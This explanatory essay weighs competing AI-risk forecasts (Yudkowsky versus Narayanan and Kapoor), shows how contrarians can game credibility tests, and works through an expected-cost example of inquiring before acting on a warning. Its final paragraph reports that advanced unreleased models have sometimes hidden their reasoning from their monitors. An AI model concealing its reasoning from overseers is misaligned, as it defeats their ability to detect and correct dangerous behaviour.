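Yudkowsky's track record is mixed. He raised a mistaken early alarm about nanotechnology but also made some impressive predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast decades of slow adoption, and little of that can be checked yet. Cautious forecasters have underestimated AI's progress, but how fast AI improves is mostly a separate question from how fast hospitals and factories will adopt it.

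Yudkowsky held his view before it was common, which is good evidence that he reached it independently. Many people who now share it learned it from him or his readers, so counting them adds little evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's agreement adds more, because they could test the argument against decades of their own work on neural networks. Sceptics can also lack independence from each other, as when they rely on the same history of electricity and computers that Narayanan and Kapoor use.

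Interests don't help much in choosing between the two pairs. Yudkowsky has a book to sell, but his argument is older than the AI industry. Narayanan and Kapoor are university scientists, but they too have taken a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon. Critics have now given both sides detailed answers as well as insults.

A listener who asks all six questions would find that both positions deserve a serious hearing and neither justifies near-certainty. Yudkowsky's argument is weakest at the step from misbehaving models to human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is weakest on what happens inside the AI companies. Evidence on those two points would help more than another count of each side's supporters.

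### How a contrarian would score

A habitual contrarian would score higher on the six questions than he should. He can easily answer the one about mechanism, because anyone with some imagination can describe how a disaster might happen. Adding detail makes his story more convincing, although each added step makes the whole story less likely to be true.

A dissenter can also make a claim that only appears testable. He predicts a common event, such as a bad month for shares, and then presents it as confirmation that a collapse is coming. If the collapse doesn't arrive, he moves the date.

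Forecasters can easily fake a track record that they compile themselves. A reader who commented on Clarke's article pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city and forecast a slump in each. If he started 100 blogs and five cities slumped, he could delete the other 95 blogs and have five correct predictions and no misses. Only a record that somebody else has kept from the beginning prevents this.

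A contrarian who always rejects the consensus depends on it as completely as the guru's followers depend on the guru, though he looks independent because he disagrees with everyone. He would have rejected the consensus whether it was right or wrong, so his disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. It helps to ask him which alarming claims he thinks are false and which popular views he accepts. A careful dissenter can answer easily because she agrees with most experts about most things.

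He may also appear to have suffered for his views. People laugh at him and institutions don't invite him, but this treatment can attract an audience that buys his newsletter. The Cassandra coefficient adds to the problem, since the blogger who applied it to the Madoff case counted an off-putting personality in the warner's favor.

Critics get tired, so a warner who makes 50 claims and gets answers to 30 can say that nobody has refuted the other 20. Critics can also cheat. Clarke notes that the American tobacco industry bought experts to say that smoking was not a problem, and a long technical reply can look like an answer to people who don't read it. A fairer test is to ask the warner for his single best argument and see whether anyone has answered it.

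A contrarian whose answers are taken at face value might score well on every test except track record. Track record is therefore the most useful test for catching contrarians, although it is the hardest to apply to someone who warns about rare disasters. When there is no record, listeners should rely mostly on specific claims the warner wrote down before the outcome was known.

### Believing a warning and acting on it

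An official can have good reason to act on a warning she thinks is probably false. Suppose she goes through the questions and decides that a warning has a 5% chance of being true. The disaster would cost $500 billion, and a full precaution that would prevent it costs $40 billion. An inquiry costs $0.1 billion. It has an 80% chance of finding the danger if it is real and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it isn't.

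| Policy (expected cost in $ billions) | Inquiry | Precaution | Disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Take the precaution now | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Inquire, and take the precaution only if the inquiry finds a danger | 0.1 | 5.4 | 5 | 10.5 |

The inquiry finds a danger in 13.5% of cases, correctly in 4% of cases and wrongly in 9.5%. Taking the $40 billion precaution whenever it does so costs $5.4 billion on average. The inquiry misses a real danger in another 1% of cases, which adds an average of $5 billion. Inquiring first is therefore much cheaper than ignoring the warning or taking the precaution immediately.

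Even after an inquiry reports a danger, the chance that it is real is only about 30% (4/13.5), so the official should still think the warning is probably wrong. But the expected loss is 30% of $500 billion, or about $150 billion, which is far more than the precaution costs. With these figures, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 8%.

The inquiry would also not have been worthwhile if she had started with a chance below about 1%, because its false alarms would too often have led to an expensive precaution. This is why it is reasonable to ignore most warnings. The six questions can't settle who is right, but they are still useful because they only need to separate warnings at 5% from those far below 1%.

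There are usually options between doing nothing and doing everything. IBM's account of *Warnings* describes two. One is to watch for signs that the danger is growing, and the other is to hedge by preparing a response in case the warning proves correct. Clarke also proposes a National Warning Office in the White House, which would look for dangers that no other part of government is handling. Bayesian Investor thought the office cheap enough to be worth trying but saw little sign that it would make much difference. At the Federal Reserve, someone with that job might at least have brought Bies an answer.

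For AI, the calculation depends heavily on how many real dangers the inquiry detects. According to Mills, the most advanced unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. If the inquiry in the example found only 20% of real dangers instead of 80%, inquiring first would cost $24.3 billion on average, barely less than ignoring the warning. Raising the detection rate to 80% would save almost $14 billion, so it would then be worth paying a great deal for inspections that are harder to fool.
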